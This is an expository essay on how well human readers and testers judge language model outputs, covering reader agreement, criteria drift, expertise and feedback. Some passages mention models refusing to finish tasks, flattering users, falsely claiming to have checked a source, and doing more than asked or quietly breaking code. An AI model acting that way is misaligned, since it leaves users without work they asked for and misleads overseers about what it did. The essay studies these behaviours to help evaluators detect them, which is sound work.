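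The complaint that ChatGPT grew lazy in the winter of 2023 is harder to settle. Users said that it had begun refusing to finish tasks after Thanksgiving, and some guessed that it had learned from its training text that people slow down in December. The developer Rob Lynch tested this by telling GPT-4 Turbo, in its instructions, that the month was either May or December. Science Times (2023) reports that the December answers were shorter by a statistically significant margin, but that the AI researcher Ian Arawjo considered the test flawed. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* puts the difference at about 5% and calls the winter theory "not proven".

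Even if the 5% were real, it would hardly explain a model refusing to finish a task. But users could still be right that something had changed, even if the theory was wrong. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and promised to look into them. In a statement quoted in TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled*, it said it had not updated the model since 11 November. That was shortly before Thanksgiving, so the November update might have been the cause. A log of such complaints should therefore record what people observed separately from how they explained it.

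### Why an unchanged model can seem to get worse

People may also become harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for this in 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena. They used only votes on models whose versions stayed fixed between May 2023 and August 2024. Apart from choosing a winner or a tie, a voter can press a button for "both are bad". If q₁ and q₂ are the quality of the two answers as the voter sees them, and r is the lowest quality the voter will accept, then the voter presses that button when

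max(q₁, q₂) < r

Suppose two answers deserve 6 and 5 out of 10. A voter who requires at least 5 picks the first. A year later, after using better models, the same voter may require at least 7 and reject both, although the first is still better.

The votes fit this pattern. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Chen and colleagues found 14 pairs with plenty of votes in both years, and the share rose in all 14, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Of 18 frequently judged models, 17 seemed to be getting worse, though none had changed. But the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat in 2024.

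The same voters became harsher over time, so the cause was not just a change in who was voting. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues identify voters by network address, which several people can share, and their data don't include the text of the prompts. They controlled for language, topic and several measures of difficulty, but people may have started asking harder questions in ways those measures don't capture. Whether the voters became harsher or their questions became harder, a model that hasn't changed will seem to get worse.

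Complaints that a model has got worse therefore deserve more suspicion than other things readers report. The person complaining usually compares today's answer with a memory of last year's. To check such an impression, a reader can save some old answers, send the same prompts again, and ask a colleague to compare the two sets without knowing which is which. The Arena votes suggest that such side-by-side comparisons stay consistent even as people's standards rise.

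### The missing hit rate

These cases don't show how often a reader's hunch is right, because they are biased towards successes. A company has little reason to report that a tester found a model slightly cold and was mistaken. Testers probably also remember hunches that proved right, such as the unease about GPT-4o, better than those that proved wrong.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before it withdrew the April one. The testers' warning that the April update felt slightly off was very strong if they had said this about no other update, but it carried almost no information if they had thought the same of every update. OpenAI did not report how many updates they said this about in its account of the episode.

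Suppose a company releases 40 updates, and four of them have a serious fault that its tests miss.

| | Testers object | Testers do not object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious fault | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| No serious fault | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Total | 9 | 31 | 40 |

The testers are right in three of their nine objections, which may well justify delaying an update for a few days whenever they object. But if they had objected to 27 of the 36 sound updates instead of six, they would be right only three times in 30, and the company would soon stop listening. In both cases, the public would hear about the same three ignored warnings.

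A log of what a reader opened and noticed is not enough to find the hit rate. She would also have to write down each hunch before anyone knows whether it is right, and each entry would need:

- the version of the model, the date and the reader's name
- a prediction that could turn out to be false
- what the existing tests showed at the time
- how and when somebody will check the prediction, and the result

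The prediction needs the most care because a vague one, such as "it feels off", can't be proved wrong. Almost any fault that appears later will seem to confirm it. The GPT-4o testers could have made a specific prediction, such as "the new version praises bad business plans more often than the old one", and checked it in an afternoon by sending both versions 50 bad plans.

The company should also record faults that its readers missed but users or tests later found. Without these entries, the log would show how many hunches were right but not how many faults the readers overlooked, such as the flattery in the March version of GPT-4o. Someone other than the reader should judge the results, and unchecked hunches should stay in the log as unresolved.

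Such a log takes time to become useful. If ten of the first 30 hunches prove right, the true hit rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 51%. Even that range would rule out the claims that readers are nearly always right or hardly ever right.

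## Whether readers agree with each other and with themselves

A log of hunches is more useful if another reader would have made the same entries, but often they wouldn't have. Two readers may want different things from an answer, one reader may judge the same answer differently a few days later, or a team may use a word such as "helpful" for several qualities without noticing. All three problems produce mismatched verdicts, but they have different causes, and fixing one can hide another.

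### Fifty-three readers and 300 essays

Examiners had this problem long before language models existed. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, asked 53 distinguished readers to grade 300 papers by first-year college students. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives. The researchers gave them no criteria, in order to see how people grade without instructions.

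Of the 300 papers, 94% received at least seven different grades out of a possible nine, and none received fewer than five. This spread overstates the disagreement, because with 53 readers a single eccentric can add a grade to the range. The correlation between readers is more informative. The median was 0.31, where 1 would mean that two readers' grades rose and fell exactly together and 0 that they were unrelated. Marking every paper down by the same amount doesn't change the correlation, so these readers must have disagreed about which papers were better, not just graded more or less harshly.

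Diederich and colleagues found that more than half of the variation in grades was either random or peculiar to one reader. The rest reflected a core of agreement about general merit and five "schools of thought". Of the two most distinct schools, one cared about ideas and the other about mechanics, such as grammar. Careful readers from these two schools could therefore disagree about a grade.

### How examiners raised agreement

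In *Writing Assessment as a Field of Study*, Huot credits a 1966 study by Godshalk, Swineford and Coffman with setting out how to get independent readers to agree. Their readers gave each essay a quick overall score of 1, 2 or 3. Before they began, they discussed sample essays, now often called anchors. Then everyone scored the same set of answers and heard how the group had scored them. The organisers didn't name readers whose standards differed from the group's, because they expected those readers to notice and adjust. The organisers repeated the exercise several times in the first two days.

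Even with directions of this kind, agreement stayed modest. In December 1963, about 80,000 candidates for American colleges wrote a 20-minute essay, and 145 readers judged the essays as a whole. Coffman, McConville and Myers (1964), in *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963*, put the average reliability of a single reading at 0.41, on a scale where 1 means that readers add no error at all. The official score was the sum of two readings, which had a reliability of 0.577. A standard formula explains the gain. If one reading has reliability r, the sum of k readings has

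R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.41 and two readings, this gives a reliability of 0.58, almost exactly what Coffman and colleagues measured. Reaching 0.8 would have taken six readers per essay. On the last day, the reliability of a single reading fell to 0.26, probably because the readers relaxed near the end. At that level, two readings together are only as reliable as one on an average day.

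Guidance seems to have helped, but adding scores together helped at least as much. The comparison with 1961 is rough, since different people read different essays. Huot also points out that examiners developed this kind of scoring to produce reliable scores. Agreement among readers trained this way therefore doesn't show that they have learned to recognise good writing.

### Agreement on answers from language models

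Recent studies of model outputs report anything from poor to almost perfect agreement among readers. At the high end, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.967 among nine people who scored 300 answers. Correlations that high are easiest to reach when the answers differ greatly in quality, because large differences are easy to see. In *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026), three people with experience of writing literature surveys judged 40 computer-written ones using a shared scoring guide, and their average Cohen's kappa was above 0.80.

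Agreement was lower in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), where people rated models' interpretations of what someone had said. The reliability of one person's ratings was between 0.49 and 0.55 on the three criteria, not far above that of the 1963 essay readers. The reliability of the averaged ratings was acceptable, as expected from the formula, because averaging three readers' ratings raises a reliability of 0.5 to 0.75.

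Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, show that how well the same readers agree about the same outputs depends on what they are asked to judge. Eight people rated the similarity of pairs of chatbot answers from 1 to 5, with three people judging each of 90 pairs. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 for form (layout and wording), 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for meaning, which is usually what an evaluator most wants to know about. Most of the disagreements were small, and any two readers were within a point of each other about 80% of the time.

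In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of agents that repair software by looking at the screen, two reviewers read the same 32 transcripts. They agreed every time on whether the agent had observed the relevant behaviour, and 87.5% of the time on whether it had checked the screen again after its edits. They agreed less about how the agent had interpreted what it saw and diagnosed the fault. In many of these disagreements, one reviewer wrote that a step didn't happen and the other wrote that the transcript didn't show whether it had.

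High agreement between raters can be weak evidence of reliability when one verdict is much more common than the others. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that three raters trained on the same guidelines all gave the same verdict 81% of the time. But if three people read none of the answers and each gave the most common verdict to 93% of them at random, all three would still agree on about 80%. The researchers used raw agreement because measures such as kappa are unreliable when nearly all verdicts are the same. They also compared the raters with more experienced annotators on 210 examples, and the verdicts matched 91% of the time on average. This is more convincing, though having one very common verdict can inflate this figure too.

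### The same reader two weeks later

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, tested whether people agree with themselves by paying 16 crowdworkers to label the same 200 texts twice, two weeks apart. The texts were not model outputs, and the tasks, such as deciding whether a text was offensive, were simpler than judging a chatbot's reply. Even so, workers gave the same label both times in only 74.2% of cases, and two different workers gave the same label in 66.7%.

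These figures suggest that much of the disagreement between workers comes from inconsistency rather than differences of opinion. Two readers with identical views, each as inconsistent as these workers, would agree with each other only about 74% of the time, the same rate at which the workers agreed with themselves. Inconsistency could therefore account for about 26 of the 33 percentage points of disagreement between workers, and lasting differences between people for only seven or eight. If the workers remembered some of their earlier labels, they were even less consistent than they appeared.

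Every worker's consistency was between 67.5% and 81.5%, so a few careless people can't explain the result. The researchers probably lowered consistency by choosing texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Abercrombie and colleagues also searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves, which is very few even though many of the other papers had no reason to report it.

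The readers who compared chatbot answers were more consistent with themselves. Qiu and colleagues showed them some pairs again after a long delay, with the two answers in the opposite order. Out of 24 repeats for each question, the readers gave the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning, and their scores never changed by more than one point. On meaning, the readers were each consistent over time but agreed poorly with one another. They may well have had different, lasting ideas of what it means for two answers to say the same thing, although 24 repeats are too few to be sure.

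(Model readers have the same weakness. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), a model called Qwen 3 gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases on one benchmark.)

Rereading is practical because it doesn't require an expert to supply the right answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses it as a way for an employer to check how carefully annotators work, by comparing each person's second label with their first. But people may remember their first label. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes a check that doesn't require anyone to judge the same thing twice. A reader who prefers answer A to B, and B to C, should also prefer A to C. Someone who chooses at random has a three in four chance of passing on any one set of three answers, so the check needs many sets. It also can't detect a consistent bias, such as always picking the longest answer.

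### One word, several criteria

People who seem to disagree about an answer have sometimes judged different things. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) examines the reasons people gave when they judged whether one sentence follows from another. They often disagreed because they thought the text addressed different questions, and so judged the truth of different claims. In about 13% of the data, people gave the same label even though they had understood the text differently.

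The museum chatbot's reply could cause both problems. If two readers are asked whether it is helpful, one may consider only whether it answers the question about Monday, and the other whether the woman's mother will be able to get into the building, so they may give it a 5 and a 2. They may also both give it a 3, which would count as agreement even if one marked it down for the missing wheelchair information and the other because the remark about a wonderful outing irritated her.

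Itzhak and colleagues note that people who test models using similar criteria can also weigh those criteria differently, and so prefer different answers when both are correct. Published evaluations have the same difficulty, as the two meanings of "fluency" showed. Only a quarter of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed used earlier work to justify their choice of qualities.

### Criteria that change during the reading

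A reader's own criteria can also change as she works. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They built EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a model's outputs. The user grades some outputs by hand, and the tool selects the checks that best match those grades. In a qualitative study of the tool, the researchers noticed that people needed criteria to grade the outputs but worked out those criteria by grading. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs they had seen.

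Suppose a reader is grading a library chatbot's replies to people who ask when their books are due. At first, her only criterion is that the date must be right.

| Reply | Verdict at first | Verdict after reply 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Right date, "you can renew online" | Pass | Fail |
| 2. Wrong date | Fail | Fail |
| 3. Right date and nothing else | Pass | Pass |
| 4. Right date, "renew it whenever you like" | Pass | Fail |
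| 5. Right date, "you can renew online unless someone has reserved the book" | Pass | Pass |

The fifth reply reminds her that borrowers can't renew a reserved book. Someone who relied on the first reply might keep the book and have to pay a fine. She adds a criterion that advice on renewing must mention this exception, then starts grading again from the first reply. The chatbot's pass rate drops from 80% to 40%, although its replies haven't changed.

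A reader who adds an exception to her criteria after seeing the fifth reply has learned something, and it would be silly to call her unreliable for it. But if she doesn't regrade the earlier replies, her notes will contain verdicts under two standards, and a chatbot whose replies she read in the morning will look better than one whose replies she read in the afternoon. She can avoid this by mixing the two chatbots' replies in random order and regrading the early ones once her criteria stop changing. A colleague who never sees the fifth reply may never think of the exception, and the two will then disagree about the first reply. Longer training beforehand could not have prevented this, because neither of them knew about the problem.

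If the reader had fixed her criteria before she began, she would have judged consistently but missed her most useful finding.

### What tone and layout do to a verdict

Readers can be consistent and agree with each other because they all respond to the same irrelevant feature. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), people marked errors in generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Assertiveness affected the errors they reported, so their error counts partly reflected tone. They also preferred the more assertive answers. Their overall preferences reflected many types of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency.

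A reader might stop to check "I think the museum is open until five" but pass over "The museum is open until five", though both depend on the same fact. The study also gives preliminary evidence that training models on people's preferences makes the models more assertive. If so, companies that train on these preferences are making their models' errors harder for readers to judge.

Qiu and colleagues later found a related effect of form, which influenced ratings of overall similarity even after they controlled for meaning (partial correlation 0.33, against 0.71 for meaning after controlling for form). This isn't necessarily a mistake, because form is a reasonable part of overall similarity. They also included three pairs of answers that looked alike but differed in content. Readers rated these pairs as less similar in meaning than ordinary dissimilar pairs, yet gave two of them higher overall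 similarity scores and the third the same score. The researchers acknowledge that three pairs provide only weak evidence.

Users' expectations of a model may also affect how they rate it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that users' ratings reflect their expectations more than the model's performance. Participants worked with models under different framings, and a model judge scored what they produced. Three people also scored a sample without knowing which model or framing was involved. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58 for image generation, but at only 0.17 and 0.16 for the other two tasks, writing outreach messages and inventing acronyms. On those two tasks, it is therefore hard to be confident about how well the models performed or how far users' ratings differed from that performance.

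Hiding the model's name is an easy precaution against bias from the reader's expectations. Tone is harder to hide, but the reader can list and check an answer's factual claims before judging its quality.

### When disagreement is the finding

Many researchers now object to treating disagreement as a defect. Readers with different needs can rightly reach different verdicts. If five beginners rate an explanation 5 out of 5 and five experts rate it 1, the average of 3 describes neither group's experience.

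Itzhak and colleagues provide a more realistic example. They also compared GPT-5.1 with the older GPT-4o for their four simulated users. On the original coding problems, GPT-5.1 won 9% of comparisons for the beginner, 16% for the intermediate learner, 63% for the researcher and 88% for the advanced developer. The two models weren't nearly level for any of the four users, but the average of 44% makes them look that way. Averaging real people's verdicts would hide their differences in the same way.

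Majority voting can be worse than averaging, because it removes the minority view completely. The young woman who found a chatbot patronising was one tester in a varied group, which might well have voted that the tone was fine. About 30% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read describe how the researchers resolved disagreements. Of these, 38% used majority voting, the most common method, and 24% used averaging.

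The essay examiners were right to add scores together, since much of the variation in their readers' grades was random. Averaging removes real differences between readers along with random error, so it is a good idea only when those differences don't matter. This objection to averaging can also become an excuse, because a careless reader can always say she has her own perspective.

### Telling a real difference from a careless one

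Abercrombie and colleagues suggest comparing how well readers agree with one another and how well they agree with themselves.

| | Readers disagree with one another | Readers agree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| **Each reader is steady** | They hold different views | The case is clear |
| **Readers change their verdicts** | The case is ambiguous or difficult, or the readers are careless | They share an error, or opinions are shifting |

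The idea is sensible, but it failed its first test. Two researchers labelled the same texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across tasks. The labels they settled on did not explain which texts people had judged consistently. With only 16 workers and 50 texts per task, the test could have missed a real connection. Still, rereading alone apparently can't show why people disagree. It also can't show whether a changed verdict comes from a difficult text or a tired reader.

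Rereading is more useful in combination with written reasons and discussion. A team could proceed like this:

1. Each reader writes a verdict and a reason, and quotes the passage that supports it, before seeing anyone else's.
2. Some weeks later, the readers judge the disputed outputs again, mixed with undisputed ones and without their old verdicts.
3. They discuss the disputes in which both of them have kept to their verdicts.

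If a reader drops her objection when a colleague shows her a sentence she missed, the objection came from an oversight. Two readers who accept the same facts and still differ probably have a real disagreement. For example, both may know that the museum reply gives the right hours and omits wheelchair access. One passes it because the woman asked only about the hours, and the other fails it because the woman mentioned the wheelchair for a reason. The team should then report both verdicts and say which users each one concerns. A reader who sticks to her verdict can still be wrong, so the quoted passages matter more than her persistence.

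Readers discuss their verdicts last because people tend to give way to a confident colleague. Discussion also changes fewer verdicts than one might expect. The reviewers in *CUA-SWE* disagreed on 110 entries, and after examining them the team changed only 17 of the main reviewer's verdicts. The main reviewer may usually have been right, or many of the disagreements may have been matters of interpretation that discussion couldn't settle.

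Teams can catch obvious carelessness with less effort by including pairs of identical answers. When Qiu and colleagues did this, readers gave those pairs the top score for similarity 46 times out of 48. This shows that the readers were paying attention, but not that they judged the harder pairs well.

### What the remedies cost

A codebook is the obvious remedy when readers use one word for several criteria, and the high agreement in *DeepSurvey-Bench* suggests that a shared guide can work well. But readers with a codebook look for what it lists and stop looking for other things. A codebook can also push them towards easier questions. For example, Mei and colleagues used lenient marking, which left less to interpretation, but their readers didn't record whether the information in a paper was any good. An "other" category and some open-ended reading beforehand reduce both problems.

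Paired comparison, in which a reader says which of two outputs is better, mainly helps when some readers are harsher than others. A harsh reader and a lenient one can pick the same winner even if they would never give it the same mark. Paired comparison would have helped less with the essay readers of 1961, who disagreed about the order of the papers. It also draws attention to differences, so it tends to hide faults that the two outputs share. If both chatbots falsely say they have checked the museum's website, the reader will pick the one with the better answer and record only that choice. The number of judgements also grows quickly. Comparing every pair among 20 outputs takes 190, which is one reason Amidei suggests using transitivity to infer some of them.

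In independent double reading, two people judge the same outputs without consulting each other. This is the only one of the three remedies that measures disagreement directly, and it leaves readers free to notice whatever they like, but it takes more time. Suppose two readers can each get through 100 transcripts, a fault appears in 1% of transcripts, and each reader notices it half the time when it is there. The chance that at least one of them finds the fault is about 63% if they read different transcripts, but about 53% if they read the same ones, because rereading 100 transcripts is less likely to reveal a missed fault than reading 100 new ones.

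Two readers who are looking for faults should mostly read different transcripts. Having both read the same transcripts is more useful once they have named a fault and want to count it, and a subset is usually enough to show how far to trust the count. In *CUA-SWE*, two people read 32 transcripts. The researchers kept the labels on which agreement was poor, but called them exploratory and published the original agreement figures beside them.

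## Whether expertise makes a better reader

Close reading could be reliable in skilled hands even if most readers are unreliable, just as reading X-rays takes a trained radiologist. OpenAI seems to take this view, since it leaves its spot checks to experienced model designers. But this defence is useful only if a team can tell beforehand who the skilled readers are. Otherwise, people can explain away any failure by deciding afterwards that the reader was no expert.

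Expertise could mean knowing the subject, having practised a rating method, or having read a lot of model output, and a person can have any one of these without the others. Someone who works on disability access would notice at once that the invented museum reply ignores the wheelchair. A rater who has learned to compare every claim with the tool calls would find that the chatbot never ran a search. Someone who uses agents every day might immediately distrust the chatbot's claim that it checked the website.

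### Readers with no special skill

For *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues recruited 780 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read five short texts and judged whether a person or a machine had written them. They were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was the early model GPT-2, but only 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, when it was its successor, GPT-3.

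The readers often gave contradictory reasons. Some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a machine and others as a sign of a person. They also commented about twice as often on form, such as grammar and style, as on content, although GPT-3 already wrote fluently.

The researchers then gave 1,170 new people one of three short trainings. Accuracy was 52% after written advice on what to look for, 55% after three practice texts with explained answers, and 53% after three pairs of human and machine texts. Only the practice texts made a statistically significant difference overall, and that difference was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. People who had done the practice texts commented on content twice as often as untrained readers, but this hardly improved their guesses.

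These results don't show that training is useless, because the training lasted only a few minutes. But the readers whom Mei and colleagues trained for three weeks still reached only moderate agreement.

Inexperienced readers did no better with a later model. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested four people who seldom or never used language models for writing. These readers recognised 57% of the articles GPT-4o had written, but also attributed about 52% of the human articles to a machine. Their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5.

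### Knowing the subject

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, compared crowd workers with three English teachers. Both groups rated 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2 on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing that a machine had written some of them. The groups differed most clearly in how relevant they found each story to its prompt.

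| Readers | Human stories | GPT-2 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, separate tasks | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd workers, both stories side by side | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, separate tasks | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The teachers easily distinguished the human stories from GPT-2's, while the workers who rated them in separate tasks did not. But the same three teachers rated all 400 stories, with a week between the two sets, whereas different workers did each task. The teachers could therefore apply a standard they had formed on the human stories. When workers saw both kinds together, they too rated GPT-2's stories much lower.

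Many of the workers also rushed. About 42% of the ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story, whereas the teachers averaged 70 seconds on human-written stories and 87 on GPT-2's. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, but most workers rated only one or two. Care and practice may therefore explain much of what looks like expertise. Getting both is fairly cheap, since rating 200 stories cost $187.50 with the teachers and $144 with the crowd.

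The teachers were not very consistent either. Krippendorff's alpha for coherence was 0.14 on the human stories and 0.17 on GPT-2's. When two teachers rated 60 disputed stories again, one contradicted their own earlier rating in about 20% of cases. The teachers' average ratings over 200 stories still separated the human stories from GPT-2's, but a team that asks one teacher about one story has no such average to rely on.

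In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) made a cleaner comparison in translation by varying the readers and the method separately. They took entries from a 2020 competition between translation programs and added translations by people. Crowd workers rated each sentence from 0 to 6, and so did professional translators. Other professionals marked the errors they found, up to five per sentence, and labelled each one's type and severity. Each major error normally added 5 points to a sentence's score and each minor error added 1, so lower scores were better.

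For Chinese to English, five of the ten translations ranked as follows:

| Translation | Crowd, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator A | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Human translator B | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| VolcTrans | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| DeepMind | 3rd | 8th | 8th |
| THUNLP | 1st | 7th | 7th |

The ranking depended on who the readers were, and hardly at all on which method the professionals used. Marking errors did widen the gap between human and machine translations, and showed what was wrong with each. The two professional methods agreed much less on single sentences than on the overall ranking.

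The comparison isn't entirely fair to the crowd. Each sentence got one rating from the crowd and three from the professionals, and the crowd's averages were so close together, from 4.83 to 5.11, that small errors could change the order. The only answer key was the professionals' own error marks. But one result for English to German suggests that the professionals were better at recognising a correct translation that didn't follow the original word for word. One human translator had deliberately paraphrased, and the crowd ranked this version fifth, behind two machines, while the professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine.

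Experts can still disagree about outputs in their own subject. In HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians judge whether a model's reply meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements and found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Nearly every case had two judges, and 77% of the verdicts were favourable. Physicians guessing at random, with the same share of favourable verdicts, would have split on about 35% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore roughly 0.36.

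Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they were, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no sign that judging within one's own specialty made a difference, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person had judged, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

Missing information mattered more. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the question was ambiguous or left out context, but no higher when the medical knowledge itself was uncertain. Missing information still explained only about 3% of the variation, and most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Including more context in the cases would probably reduce disagreement somewhat.

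All the judges were physicians, so the data can't show whether doctors judge medical advice better than other people do. But the data do show that hiring doctors doesn't guarantee a team will know whether an answer is good enough.

### Knowing how models write

The strongest evidence that expertise makes a better reader comes from people who use language models all the time. Russell and colleagues began with five readers, one of whom edited AI-written text every day and recognised it almost perfectly. They then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, and all four did about as well, so in this study, at least, experience predicted who would be a good reader.

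The five experienced readers judged 300 articles in five rounds. In each round, 30 articles came from American publications and 30 from a model given the same titles. Nobody told the readers which answers were right. Their majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles. The table gives the share of the models' articles that each reader recognised.

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, avoiding known cues |
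|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Individual readers made many more mistakes than the majority vote. Counting both missed machine articles and false accusations, the average reader misjudged 28 of the 300 articles, the best reader 12 and the worst 64. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 99% of the time. A company that relies on one experienced tester should expect the accuracy of an individual reader rather than that of a majority vote.

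The vote also worked well because the readers noticed different things. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24%, quotations in 22% and clarity in 20%. Only Reader 1 noticed that the models often used the same names. Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

For the last round, the researchers paid the readers to list their cues, compiled these into a guidebook, and told o1-Pro to write articles that avoided them. Four of the five readers still recognised at least 87% of these articles as AI-written, but GPT-4o, given the same guidebook, recognised only 3%. The readers may have known more than they wrote down, or GPT-4o may have been a poor reader. Anthropic has since found that more capable Claude models are better at distinguishing people's messages from a model's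 imitations of them.

Recognising that a model wrote a text is also a different task from finding its faults. Someone who evaluates a model already knows where the text came from. Familiarity with the model's habits would help her notice a new verbal tic or a change in tone, but it wouldn't help her judge whether a claim is true. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, because their readers seldom seemed to rely on it.

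Expert taste can depend on the same telltale signs. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked for short imitations of famous authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Writers with a master's degree in creative writing produced some, and models produced the rest. Then 28 readers with the same kind of degree and 516 other college-educated readers compared them in pairs, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The study gives its results as odds ratios, which correspond to these shares of comparisons won by the AI text:

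| How the model learned the style | What readers judged | Trained writers chose AI | General readers chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples | Closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Instructions and examples | Quality of the writing | 27% | 57% |
| Further training on the author's books | Closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Further training on the author's books | Quality of the writing | 58% | 70% |

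The trained writers clearly preferred human text at first, but preferred the AI text once the model had trained on the author's complete works. Before this training, they tended to reject the excerpts that detection software most readily identified as AI. Features of style, especially clichés, accounted for about 16% of that effect. After it, the software identified only 3% of the AI excerpts, down from 97%, and the effect of those features almost disappeared.

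The trained writers may have been right both times, since the second set of imitations may have been better than the first. But anyone who concluded from the first set that expert readers prefer human prose would have been wrong about the second.

The trained writers also agreed with each other much more than the general readers did. On the quality of the first set, kappa was 0.41 for the writers and 0.08 for the general readers. The writers may perceive quality more accurately, or writing programmes may teach a shared taste. The general readers' low agreement may reflect different tastes.

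### When a hunch deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition was remarkably good. They expected to disagree, but they reached largely the same conclusions in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). They treat skilled intuition as a form of recognition, and argue that it can develop only when the situation offers regular cues and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

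One of their examples is a group of nurses who cared for newborns and could detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but interviews about particular cases brought out the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A stock trader's hunches deserve less trust, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

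A single model offers plenty of regular cues, such as the names Emily and Sarah. But companies replace their models every few months, and a cue that worked on the old model may mislead readers of the new one. Reader 3 had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. When o1-Pro wrote informally, that reader's detection rate fell to 17%, from 93% in the previous round. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found expertise less often where the things being judged change, as model outputs do.

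The bigger problem is a lack of feedback. A nurse who suspects an infection soon gets a test result, but a tester who finds a model's replies slightly cold may never learn whether users would have minded. If the company changes the model because of her complaint, nobody finds out how users would have reacted to the original. If it doesn't, evidence of their reaction may arrive months later and go to a different team.

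The experienced readers in the article study did well without feedback from the researchers, probably because they had already received it in their ordinary work. Someone who edits ChatGPT's drafts every day knows where each draft came from and can compare it with writing by people. Daily users therefore learn to recognise a model's style, but they are much less likely to learn which of its confident statements are false unless they check them.

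Sometimes feedback is worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting the patients himself. A tester who suspects that a model flatters people can make a similar mistake by asking questions that invite praise and then taking the praise as proof.

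Confidence is a poor guide too. Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. In the article study, experienced readers averaged 4.39 out of 5 in confidence in the first round, only slightly above the 4.03 of people who were practically guessing.

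Professionals are often expert at one part of their work and not at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. For example, an auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. A reader who is very good at judging tone may be very bad at finding invented sources. A team should therefore ask what a reader is good at noticing, since that has little to do with years of experience with models.

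### Mistakes that take longer to find

Better models may make skilled reading harder. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the model's mistakes can be subtler than before and take longer to verify. It occasionally does more than the user asked, or changes a program in a way that quietly breaks something that used to work. Several engineers said that their own ability to check the model's work, rather than the model itself, was now the bottleneck.

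The model's writing adds to the difficulty because it is sometimes terse and written as if the reader had all of the model's context. Its notes on the code can therefore refer to details the reader has never seen. This is easy to improve, since Anthropic found that instructions could change the style.

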